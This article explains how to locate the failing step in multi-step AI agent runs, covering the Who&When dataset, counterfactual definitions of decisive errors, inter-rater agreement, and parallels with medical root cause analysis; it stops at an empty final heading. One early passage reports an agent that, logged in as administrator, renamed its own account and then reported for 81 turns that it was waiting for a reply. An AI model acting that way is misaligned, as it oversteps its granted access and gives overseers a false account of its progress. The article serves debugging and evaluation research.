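# Locating the failing step in multi-step AI agent failures

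## What it means to locate the failing step

Locating the failing step, or failure attribution, means identifying the step that caused an AI agent's run to fail and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a line of code, reads the result and chooses again, often dozens of times before it gives an answer. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and decides when the run ends. Each run produces a trace (or trajectory), which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Larger systems split the work among several agents, usually an orchestrator that plans and delegates and specialists that browse the web, open files or write code.

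Tests of agents mostly grade the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the state of the environment at the end of a run. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its last message. This grade is enough to compare two agents, but it is little help in repairing one, because it covers the model and the harness together and very different failures get the same grade.

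*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run gets the same failing grade as one in which the agent found the repository but mistyped the last command. A developer who looked only at the end of the trace would see an agent waiting and might set a shorter time limit, which would not fix the earlier fault.

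The failing step is often easier to find in ordinary software. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, a conventional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* adds that the same input may produce a different run the next time, so a developer cannot count on reproducing the fault. It also notes that one agent in a team may pass its error to another, which hides where the error began.

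### Four places where the fault can lie

It helps to sort an agent's work into four stages. Information gathering is finding the facts the task requires by searching, opening pages and files, or asking the user. Reasoning is drawing conclusions from the facts the agent has. Planning is choosing what to do, in what order, and which agent will do it. Tool execution covers the call's arguments and format, and whether the tool works. The stages recur throughout a run, so a plan may change at step 30 and a search may follow a calculation.

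In most cases, a reviewer can identify the fault by asking whether the necessary information had reached the agent's input by the step in question, and whether the plan was right. If the information was there and the agent's conclusion contradicts it, the fault is in reasoning. If it was missing, the reviewer looks at how the agent searched, or at the call that should have returned the information. If the agent correctly followed a wrong plan, the fault is in planning, even if the damage appears in a search or a calculation.

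Published lists divide failures more finely, but many of their categories fit within these broader ones. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses nine categories of failure. Its "misinterpretation of tool output" belongs to reasoning, "intent–plan misalignment" to planning and "invalid invocation" to tool execution. "Invention of new information" fits two of the broader categories, because an agent that asserts a fact it never looked up has both skipped a search and drawn an unsupported conclusion. Such boundaries caused trouble in a pilot by Wang and colleagues, whose annotators disagreed about the kind of fault until they had a short decision tree to follow. The tree separates, for instance, misreading or dropping an observation from making a wrong choice with adequate information.

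### One run from Who&When

Much of the work on attribution uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two test sets for AI assistants. Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator and specialists for the web, files and code, produced 58 of the runs (30 on GAIA, 28 on AssistantBench). The other 126 (98 and 28) come from teams that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled, one for each question. The logs from these teams have 5 to 10 steps, while the Magentic-One logs have 5 to 130. Three experts read the logs and agreed on a label for each run, consisting of the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. The best method in the first tests found the labelled step in only 14.2 percent of runs.

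The film question asks how many films appear in both of two top-ten rankings. The WebSurfer agent retrieves a ranking table at step 12, the Assistant agent compares the two rankings at step 16, and the system answers five at step 19. The correct answer is six. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to one row. The table has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* immediately below it, but the Assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left *Demon Slayer* out. The information was complete at step 12, so the error came at step 16. Step 19 is the symptom, where the failure becomes visible. The human label in Who&When is also step 16.

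This is a reasoning fault. With small, invented changes the same run could have failed in any of the other stages and still ended in the answer "five":

| Stage at fault | What happens in the run | What a developer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | At step 12 the WebSurfer copies only the nine rows visible on the screen. The Assistant compares them correctly. | How the browsing agent scrolls and extracts tables |
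| Reasoning (the real run) | The table is complete. At step 16 the Assistant puts the wrong film in tenth place. | How the system compares lists, for instance by a script |
| Planning | Before step 12 the orchestrator limits the count to English-language films, which the question never asked for. Every later step follows the plan. | How the orchestrator restates the question |
| Tool execution | At step 16 the Assistant passes the full table to a script, with a row range that stops at nine. The script runs without an error message. | The tool's interface and its checks on arguments |

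All four versions get the same grade, and all four have the same last step. The repairs have almost nothing in common.

Some failures fall outside the four stages. Wang and colleagues scanned the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of the 25, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the web surfer. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier in the run, but the harness produced the answer that received the failing grade.

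### The formal definition of a decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define the target of attribution by a thought experiment: if someone had corrected this one mistake, would the run have succeeded? A run τ is a sequence of states and actions in which exactly one agent acts at each step t. Its result is Z(τ), with Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success. (The convention varies; *ReCast* (2026) has 1 for success.)

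Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run. The intervention leaves every step before t as it was, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one and adjusts the actions after it. Call the modified run τ′. Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

A mistake with Δ(i, t) = 1 is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

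(i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t among all pairs for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

Agent i\* is the failure-responsible agent, and t\* is the decisive error step. In the film run, correcting step 16 puts *Demon Slayer* back into the comparison, so the count becomes six and the run succeeds. Correcting step 19 also makes the run succeed, because it replaces "five" with "six" in the final answer. Without the rule of choosing the earliest such step, step 19, which only shows the symptom, would qualify as the decisive error just as well as step 16, where the error occurred.

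### Two readings of the same formula

The definition leaves open the important question of what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that everything after step t is also made correct, which we can call the perfect-continuation reading.

An invented detour in the film run shows the formula's effect. The WebSurfer opens the ranking for the wrong year at step 4, then corrects this by opening the right page at step 6, adding two steps to the run. For step 4, the formula replaces the wrong page with the right one and makes all later actions correct, which also removes the misreading at step 16. The run then succeeds, so Δ = 1 for step 4. Because step 4 comes before step 16, it becomes the decisive error, even though the agents had already repaired it and it contributed nothing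 to the failure.

This result is general. If every action after t is correct, the run succeeds whenever the task is still achievable at t. The task is nearly always still achievable at the earliest mistake, unless no correct action could have completed it, for instance because the only source is offline. On this reading, the formula almost always picks out the first mistake in the run, and the counterfactual test adds almost nothing. If the definition did not restrict the candidates to mistakes, the first step of almost every run would qualify.

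Several later papers avoid this by letting the agent continue on its own after the correction. *HPFA* (2026) keeps the steps before k fixed, replaces step k, and regenerates all later steps under a fixed protocol. It defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement can recover the outcome. *ReCast* also re-executes the run from the corrected action, and Deng and colleagues ask their judge model whether the run would succeed "with later execution continuing from the corrected state". Under this replay reading, correcting step 4 of the extended film run brings the agents to the same table two steps sooner, but the Assistant may well misread it again. If it does, the run still fails, so step 4 does not qualify and the decisive error is step 16.

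Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the Assistant might read the table correctly on another attempt, and step 4 would then qualify. If a rule requires only that some replacement *can* lead to success, one lucky continuation is enough. The result also depends on the replacement, since a "correction" at step 4 that already contained the answer six would make any run succeed. *HPFA* limits this by requiring a replacement of the same granularity as the original step.

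Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, deal with chance by measuring it. They write V(hₜ) for the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from the history up to step t with the steps it has left, and estimate it by restarting the agent from that point many times. The loss at step t is the drop

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. (This Δ is a difference between probabilities, unlike the yes-or-no Δ of Zhang and colleagues.) Over a failed run the drops add up to the agent's success rate at the start, so each step has a share of the loss. Say the agents answer the film question correctly in 60 percent of attempts. If V is still 0.60 just before step 16, 0.06 just after it and 0 at the end, then step 16 accounts for 0.54 of the 0.60, or 90 percent, and the remaining steps for 10 percent.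 A detour like the one at step 4 would show a small dip followed by a rise.

This measurement doesn't require anyone to write a correct action. It compares the action in the trace with what the same agent would do on average at that point, so the result depends on the agent and its step budget. If a stronger model resumed the same trace, it might detect the misreading at step 17, and its chance of success would then drop very little at step 16. This dependence on the agent makes the measurement suitable for deciding when to restart this particular agent. It is less suitable for deciding whether an action was wrong in itself, because an agent that nearly always misreads tables will show hardly any drop when it misreads this one.

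The distinction matters in practice. Shen and colleagues asked judge models to mark the first mistake in failed runs of a coding agent, then measured the agent's chance of success directly before and after 95 of the marked steps. The chance did not drop at 64 of them.

Both readings also assume that there is a single step to find. If the table at step 12 lacks one film and the Assistant overlooks another at step 16, correcting only one mistake and having the agents repeat the later steps still produces a wrong count, so no step passes the replay test. In 34 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports runs that fail with no single decisive mistake, and leaves them out of its analysis of first mistakes. Its annotators also mark the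 first mistake in successful runs, where a later step has made up for it.

The human labels in Who&When follow neither reading strictly. The annotators did not re-run anything. Their instructions were to choose the agent that "made the most serious mistake" and then pick a step by that agent, whereas the formula selects by time, regardless of seriousness. Some later restatements are looser still. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the labelled step as the earliest one whose error "ultimately causes the system to fail", which omits the intervention needed to test that claim.

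### Unrecoverable steps and origins

Barke and colleagues look for the "critical failure step", which is the first failure that led to the bad outcome and that the agent never corrected. Their annotators mark every failure in a run, including those that the agents later repair, before choosing the critical one. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) similarly excludes errors that the agents correct before the end, and labels the earliest step that introduced a decisive, uncorrected error. That step keeps the label even if a later check misses the error.

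A real run from Who&When shows the difference. The agents had to find information in research papers. Who&When labels step 3 as the failing step, because the WebSurfer could not reliably get at the documents there. Barke and colleagues observe that the orchestrator got past this problem by giving the work to FileSurfer, the agent for local files. At step 33, FileSurfer tried to read a file at a path that did not exist, although the download was stored elsewhere, and the run never recovered. They therefore label step 33. A developer who improved only the web access would leave in place an agent that invents file paths, though one can object that FileSurfer would not have had the job without the trouble at step 3.

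In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "unrecoverable" empirically, to mean that they saw no recovery, which does not prove that recovery was impossible. They also separate three moments that the phrase "first unrecoverable step" tends to conflate. In one of their examples, the agent commits the decisive error at step 4 but could still save the run until step 7, after which no correct recovery follows. The first observable sign of failure appears at step 14. The critical failure step of Barke and colleagues corresponds to step 4 here, not step 7. Shen and colleagues measure a counterpart to step 7, the point of no return, from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15 percent with a stated statistical confidence.

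Wang and colleagues use "origin" to mean the earliest step at which the run departed from a correct state in a way that led to the failure. Like the critical failure step, the origin excludes mistakes that were later repaired, but it can come earlier, in a plan or note that no agent has acted on yet. If the orchestrator had written in its notes at step 2 that *Wonder Woman 1984* was a top-ten film, and the Assistant had relied on that note at step 16, the origin would be step 2.

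Wang and colleagues compared the step they identified as each failure's origin with the human-labelled step in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. In the remaining 11, the origin came later. In most of these, the labelled step was an error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because a language model annotated the origins and its agreement with humans was not checked, although Wang and colleagues reviewed the 11 later cases by hand.

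For the film run with the invented detour at step 4, the definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Step |
|---|---|
| First mistake | 4 |
| Decisive error, perfect continuation | 4 |
| Decisive error, replay | 16, or 4 if the agents happen to read the table correctly the second time |
| Critical failure step | 16 |
| Origin | 16 |
| Point of no return | 19, if the agents might still have rechecked the table before answering |
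| Symptom | 19 |

The right definition of the failing step depends on the use. A developer who wants to change the agent's instructions or tools needs the origin of the failure, while someone building a monitor that stops hopeless runs needs the point of no return. When a method that looks for one of these is scored against labels for another, a correct answer counts as a miss.

Papers also differ in what they count as a step. Who&When counts each message in the log as a step and numbers them from zero. Zhao and colleagues count one turn of the agent, including its reasoning and action, as a step. Barke and colleagues include runs from a system for handling cloud incidents, which have a median of three steps and an average of eight substeps per step. A random guess is right a third of the time in a three-step run, but less than 1% of the time in a 130-step run.

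### How to measure agreement between reviewers

The same problem of chance arises when two people label the same runs. Raw agreement, the share of runs to which they give the same label, looks high whenever there are few labels or one of them is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that reviewers A and B each decide, for 100 failed runs, whether the fault lay in reasoning or in another stage (the numbers are invented):

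| | B: reasoning | B: other stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A: other stage | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 25 = 75 runs, an observed agreement of 0.75. If each had kept the same habits but assigned labels at random, both would have said "reasoning" in 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 of the runs and "other stage" in 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. Expected agreement is therefore 0.53, and

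κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47.

The reviewers' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement, as measured by kappa. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Barke and colleagues follow a common convention that treats 0.8 to 1.0 as near perfect.

Lopsided labels can sharply lower kappa. If each reviewer labels 90 of the 100 runs "reasoning" and they agree on 86 runs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.22. A high kappa shows that reviewers apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be a poor one. For example, two reviewers who both label the first mistake will agree on step 4 of the extended film run.

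Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers. With three, Barke and colleagues calculate it for each pair and take the mean. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of reviewers, and gaps where someone has skipped a run. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

In the table, the observed disagreement is 25 of 100, or 0.25. The expected disagreement is calculated from the pool of all 200 labels, of which 125 are "reasoning" and 75 are "other stage". Two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 2 × 125 × 75 / (200 × 199) = 0.471. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.471 = 0.47, the same as kappa to two decimals.

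Kappa and alpha can give very different results for step numbers. Basic kappa treats steps 16 and 17 as no closer than steps 16 and 3. Alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the steps, so the first pair counts 1 and the second 169. Two reviewers who are regularly one step apart would then score close to 1 on alpha and near zero on kappa.

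## How medicine reviews cases and classifies errors

Hospitals were looking for the failing step in a patient's care long before AI agents existed. Many people contribute to that care, and an early mistake may only show days later. Statistics alone don't locate the mistake. Wald and Shojania point out in *Root Cause Analysis* that US regulators have counted major transfusion errors since the mid-1970s, and that such counts suit complications that occur fairly often. For rare but serious errors, medicine borrowed methods of case investigation from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

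### From choosing a case to following up

The older format is the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting at which a hospital department, traditionally surgery, discusses its own deaths and complications. A clinician presents a case in chronological order. Colleagues from several disciplines then discuss what contributed to the outcome and whether it was preventable, and agree on changes in practice. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) want to use the same format for failures of clinical AI. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, they stress that clinicians use the meeting to reconstruct how each bad outcome happened, rather than just to count bad outcomes.

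A root cause analysis is a separate, formal investigation of one serious event. In *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine*, Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost (2008) reduce it to three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what can prevent it from happening again. They cite an estimate that each analysis takes 20 to 90 person-hours, so a hospital has to choose which events to analyze.

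The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has required an analysis of every "sentinel event", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, since 1997, according to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site. IHI's *RCA2*, a guideline from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, instead ranks events by risk and also covers close calls. In *Implementation of a standardized tool for root cause analysis selection*, Wahlstedt, Levy and Scott (2025) applied an RCA2 algorithm to 104 cases from the US Veterans Affairs health system. It recommended nearly 57 percent for analysis, while only 17 percent met the institution's existing criteria. Departments with many minor events have to be more selective. In one French university hospital, 20 departmental committees reviewed 1,707 adverse events in a year and fully analysed 91,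 or about 5 percent, according to *Experience feedback committees* by François, Lecoanet and colleagues (2018).

Once a hospital has chosen a case, a team from several disciplines builds the timeline. It reads the patient's records, interviews staff and may check who was on duty. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) notes that these sources vary in reliability and that the interviews depend on what staff are able and willing to say. The team must finish within 45 days in the United States and 60 in the United Kingdom.

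The team then uses the timeline to identify the mistakes that led to the event, and looks for the conditions that made each one likely. These contributing factors may lie in the task, the team, the staffing, the work environment or the hospital's management, and some come from outside the hospital. In one of PSNet's examples, a patient on blood thinners bled after an injected vaccination at a hospital under regulatory pressure to vaccinate more people.

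The team derives corrective actions from the factors. Wu and colleagues call an action strong if it is highly likely to reduce harm, as when a hospital redesigns a product or process. The two most common recommendations, retraining staff and writing a new policy, are weak. The last stage is follow-up. The Veterans Affairs system requires each analysis to include a plan for verifying that the action worked, but leaves the checking to the individual hospital. Wu and colleagues argue that medicine therefore omits a fourth question, whether the risk of recurrence has fallen.

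### Active errors and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason introduced the distinction between active errors and latent conditions. People make active errors while working directly with the system, and the effects usually follow quickly. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or organisation that can exist for years before it combines with an active error to cause an accident. PSNet describes an anaesthesia provider who gave a woman in labour 1 milligram of morphine instead of 5 micrograms of a different opioid. The provider had slept for 3 of the previous 32 hours. Giving the wrong drug was the active error, and the duty schedule was a latent condition.

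In another of PSNet's cases, a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The root cause analysis found 17 distinct errors, whereas a traditional inquiry might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient to the procedure without a consent form. One error was that the cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name rather than record number. Another was that a neurosurgery resident suspected the mistake during the procedure but did not challenge the cardiologists, because they had reached a delicate point.

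Several of these errors would pass Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual test. If the nurse had waited for the form, or the scheduling system had used record numbers, the hospital would probably have treated the right patient. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of such accidents, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up. Closing any one hole would have prevented the accident, so choosing one as the root cause is partly a convention. PSNet reports that some experts prefer the name "systems analysis" to "root cause analysis" for this reason. Vincent, Irving and colleagues (2025) use that name in *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* for the method in their new edition of the London Protocol, a guide to investigating clinical incidents.

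The rule of taking the earliest decisive error gives a definite answer for an agent's run, but that answer is always a step, and latent conditions usually have no step number. In the film run from Who&When, the active error is the Assistant's misreading at step 16. The latent condition is a design that lets a language model compare two rankings by reading them when a short script could do it. The harness that printed final answers after a content filter had cut off the orchestrator is another latent condition. An annotator who must name an agent and a step cannot record it, which may be one reason the labels for those runs mostly name the web surfer.

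### Classifying diagnostic errors

Diagnosis is more like an agent's task than surgery is, because the doctor collects information, forms hypotheses, decides what to check next and relies on tests that other people run. Three schemes for classifying diagnostic errors are widely known.

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error, using patient records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. They sorted the causes into no-fault (such as an atypical course of the disease), system-related (such as an unavailable test) and cognitive (such as misinterpreting a result). Seven cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93 they counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, an average of 5.9 per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the 100 cases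 and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 had both.

*Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* draws on this scheme and lists its categories of cognitive error as faulty knowledge, faulty data collection and faulty synthesis. In the 100 cases, the doctors mostly knew enough to make the right diagnosis but put the facts together wrongly. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

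*Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) classifies errors with a taxonomy called DEER, which divides the diagnostic process into seven steps: access to care, history taking, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral and follow-up. A reviewer first decides which step failed and then what went wrong there. If several steps failed, the reviewer chooses the one that contributed most as the primary category. This rule is close to the instruction for Who&When, whose annotators looked for the most serious mistake, and differs from any rule that selects the earliest one.

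The 583 cases came from a survey in which doctors described errors they had made or seen. The primary error was in testing in 44 percent of cases, assessment in 32 percent, history taking and physical examination in 10 percent each, and referral in 3 percent. Two of the investigators classified 60 cases independently, and their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.58. Testing ranks first partly because the category is broad, covering everything from the decision to order a test, through the laboratory's work, to the doctor's reading of the result. The most frequent specific error, found in 19 percent of cases, was an assessment error in which the doctor failed to consider the right diagnosis or considered it too late.

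Schiff and colleagues doubt that reviewers can always separate errors in testing from errors in assessment. If a doctor never thinks of anaemia and so doesn't order the blood test that would reveal it, the missing test and the missing idea are the same error. Schiff and colleagues recorded a secondary error in 179 cases, or 31 percent, and found far fewer contributing factors than Graber and colleagues did. The methods probably explain much of the gap, because the number of causes reviewers find depends partly on how hard they look. Schiff and colleagues had only the doctors' written accounts, some of them a few words long, whereas Graber and colleagues could read records and ask questions.

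*Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients Under Investigation* found the same overlap statistically in hospital patients with suspected COVID-19. When it tested the DEER faults one at a time, faults in history taking, examination, testing, follow-up, teamwork and assessment were each associated with diagnostic error. With all the faults in one model, only assessment remained significant. The study estimated that eliminating assessment problems would remove about 79 percent of the errors (95 percent confidence interval, 56 to 102 percent). Without assessment in the model, eliminating any one of the faults in history taking, examination or testing would remove an estimated 20 to 37 percent. One explanation is that poor information causes errors by leading to a poor assessment. Another is that reviewers who have already found a wrong diagnosis will almost automatically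 mark the assessment as faulty. People reviewing an agent's wrong final answer can fall into the same habit, because the reasoning just before it nearly always looks wrong.

The Safer Dx instrument, from the group around the patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh, helps a reviewer decide whether there was a diagnostic error at all. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* describes the original version, in which reviewers answer 11 questions about the diagnostic process and then give an overall judgement. They look for a missed opportunity, meaning evidence that someone could have made the correct diagnosis, or made it sooner, while the case was still developing. This guards somewhat against judging a doctor by facts that emerged later. The doctor, the care team, the system or the patient may have missed the opportunity. The revised version has 13 items, each rated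 from 1 to 7, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*. The first 12 produce no score and only inform the last, which determines whether an error occurred.

Safer Dx also comes with a framework for the origins of errors. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of patient records in 21 English general practices, lists its five dimensions: the encounter between patient and doctor, performing and interpreting tests, follow-up over time, referrals, and patient-related factors. The encounter includes taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests, which DEER puts in three separate steps. One missed opportunity may involve several dimensions.

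Safer Dx helps reviewers decide whether a diagnostic error occurred, but reviewers of agent runs usually skip the equivalent question. They start from a failing grade and look for the step at fault, even though a run can fail without one, such as when the only source was offline or the question had no answer. Such a run resembles a no-fault case in medicine, and a reviewer who blames any step in it will be wrong.

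### Matching the medical categories to the four stages

The table compares the four agent stages with Graber and colleagues' scheme and with DEER. The wording of the DEER categories follows Schiff and colleagues and the Betsy Lehman Center's one-page version for hospitals, *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023).

| Agent stage | Closest medical categories | Where the match breaks down |
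|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Graber: faulty data collection. DEER: failure to obtain a critical piece of history or an examination finding; failure to order a needed test | Doctors order tests to check a suspicion, so a missing test may really be an assessment error |
| Reasoning | Graber: faulty synthesis, including premature closure. DEER: assessment; misinterpreted history, findings or tests | DEER files a misreading under the type of data, so this one stage covers parts of four DEER steps |
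| Planning | Graber: no separate category. DEER: wrong test, tests in the wrong order, missing referral or follow-up | Neither scheme treats the plan as something that can be wrong as a whole |
| Tool execution | Graber: some system-related factors. DEER: mislabelled samples, technical errors, wrong laboratory or radiology readings, unreported results | People do this work, and their mistakes may be mistakes of reasoning |
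| None of the four | Graber: no-fault errors; problems with policies and teamwork. DEER: late presentation or denied access to care | The nearest agent counterparts are impossible tasks and faults in the harness |

The match is best for information gathering. It is weakest for planning, because a doctor's plan is mostly the next test or referral, whereas an orchestrator may write out a plan for the whole task at the start.

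When a radiologist misreads a scan, the doctor who ordered it could classify the mistake as a tool execution error, because the tool returned a wrong result, while from the radiologist's point of view it is a reasoning error. Teams of agents have the same problem, since an orchestrator uses a web-browsing agent much as it would use a tool. A reviewer has to choose whose point of view to take before assigning the error to a stage.

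Missing knowledge has no clear place in the four stages. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* quotes a student who recognised acid-resistant rods in a blood culture but could not remember which pathogen they indicated, and so missed tuberculosis. Graber and colleagues' scheme classes this as faulty knowledge. If an agent made the same mistake, it could be classed as a reasoning error, because the agent had all the facts of the case, or as an information-gathering error, because it could have looked up the stain.

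Even a careful list can be ambiguous. In the 2009 version of DEER, the last part of the assessment step covers failures to recognise urgency or complications. The Betsy Lehman Center's sheet keeps that heading but repeats two entries from the testing step under it, word for word. A reviewer using this sheet could follow the list correctly and file the same misinterpreted test under either testing or assessment.

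### Whether root cause analysis reduces harm

A root cause analysis can identify the right cause without leading to a fix. Wu and colleagues describe a nurse who connected a pain-relief infusion, meant for the epidural space around the spinal cord, to an intravenous catheter. This sent a potentially lethal anaesthetic into the patient's bloodstream. The investigators found flaws in the design of the epidural catheter but thought fixing them was beyond their scope, so they recommended retraining the staff. The US Pharmacopeia, which collected reports of medication errors, had received 1,600 reports of this misconnection since 1999.

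Peerally and colleagues report a case in which a surgical team implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The analysis found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. In response, the hospital trained staff, improved its documentation, put up a poster about double checks and wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens in another patient. These measures had relied almost entirely on people being more careful, and the protocol had left the choice of lens to one person.

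Hospitals also don't complete many of the recommendations. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that 45 to 70 percent are implemented. They attribute the weakness of root cause analysis to eight problems, several of which concern the diagnosis itself. The name suggests a single root cause, using timelines tends to produce a simple story instead of an account of interacting causes, and a team may stop once it reaches a cause that everyone can accept. Problems caused by equipment suppliers are especially hard to address because the hospital cannot redesign their products.

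In 2008 Wu and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of whether root cause analysis reduces risk. The later evidence is mixed. *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention* (Charles, Hood and colleagues, 2016) reports that thorough analyses have reduced surgical errors in many subspecialties. A broader systematic review, *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020), covered 21 articles and found only two that could establish an improvement in safety, and only to some extent. Ten of the 21 named the recommendations as the main weakness. The review concluded that root cause analysis is useful for identifying immediate and remote causes, but not for putting effective measures in place.

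*Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reached a more favourable result for the Veterans Affairs system, with all ten studies in the review reporting improvements after hospitals carried out the recommendations. PSNet also cites a 2013 study in which Veterans Affairs facilities that did fewer than four root cause analyses had more adverse events than those that did more.

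These results don't necessarily contradict the 2020 review. Shah and colleagues looked only at recommendations that hospitals had implemented, which leaves out the common failure where a recommendation is never implemented. The Veterans Affairs system also has a national centre that reviews reports from many hospitals and can enforce a change across all of them. But the ten studies were retrospective and measured success in different ways. Hospitals often investigate after an unusually bad period, when the number of accidents would tend to fall even if they did nothing. A facility that does many analyses may also be more careful in other ways. The evidence that these investigations find causes is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent accidents.

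### Mui and colleagues' framework for clinical AI

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* applies this kind of review to errors and near-misses with AI tools that clinicians use, for instance to summarise records or choose medication. A review has five steps: someone detects an event, a clinician fills in a standard form, the hospital preserves the evidence, a panel from several disciplines reviews the case, and someone tracks the corrective action. The form has 12 fields, including the prompt, the model's output and the "expected safe output". In the last of these, the reporter must write what a correct response would have been, much as a counterfactual test requires a corrected action. Investigators can then add the model version, the logs and the source of the data.

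The panel classifies each event on four axes. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI system or the workflow around it produced the risk. The clinical pathway is how the event affected the patient's care, and the corrective action is the remedy. The review should be blame-free, but each remedy needs an owner and a deadline.

One of their five test cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that is dangerous if a patient with rheumatoid arthritis takes the weekly dose every day. The outside records gave no frequency, and the patient reported that the label on the bottle said daily. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended a refill of 10 milligrams daily. The classification reads, in shortened form:

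| Axis | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete medication history, and a bottle label with the wrong frequency |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to a wrong source and did not recognise a known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | A dangerous recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of the frequency, a verification step and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills |

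The automatic check is what Wu and colleagues call a strong action, because it would work even if the model made the same mistake again. The scheme is less precise about causes. In the methotrexate case, the trigger includes a defect, the incomplete record. In another case, the trigger is the ordinary task of choosing an antibiotic for an older patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. A developer who counted triggers across many cases would therefore mix latent conditions with routine work.

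The mechanisms are also less varied than they look. In four of the five cases, the prompt contained the decisive fact: the warfarin, a child's weight, an earlier blood clot, or eight years of steroid treatment. The model either failed to use that fact or lacked the knowledge of why it mattered. These are all reasoning faults by the test that separates the four stages, although each is described differently on the mechanism axis.

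Two clinicians applied the four axes to the five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but this supports the framework only weakly. The results table lists the raters as SB and PM, which match the initials of two of the authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. The labels are free text written for each case, often a sentence or more. Without a fixed list of categories, it is unclear how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement, and nobody can calculate the agreement expected by chance, so there is no kappa. The sample is also very small. Two reviewers who fully agree on only 55 percent of cases would agree on all five about once in twenty tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Mui and colleagues say the classification needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools.

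The cases also leave out the hardest part of failure attribution, which is searching a long trace for the origin of an error and separating it from later symptoms. Mui and colleagues produced each case by giving a model one prompt and recording one answer, and no doctor acted on the result. In principle, the framework covers every point where risk could enter between the patient's data and the hospital's response, but the five cases test only one step of that path.

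### What is different about an agent's run

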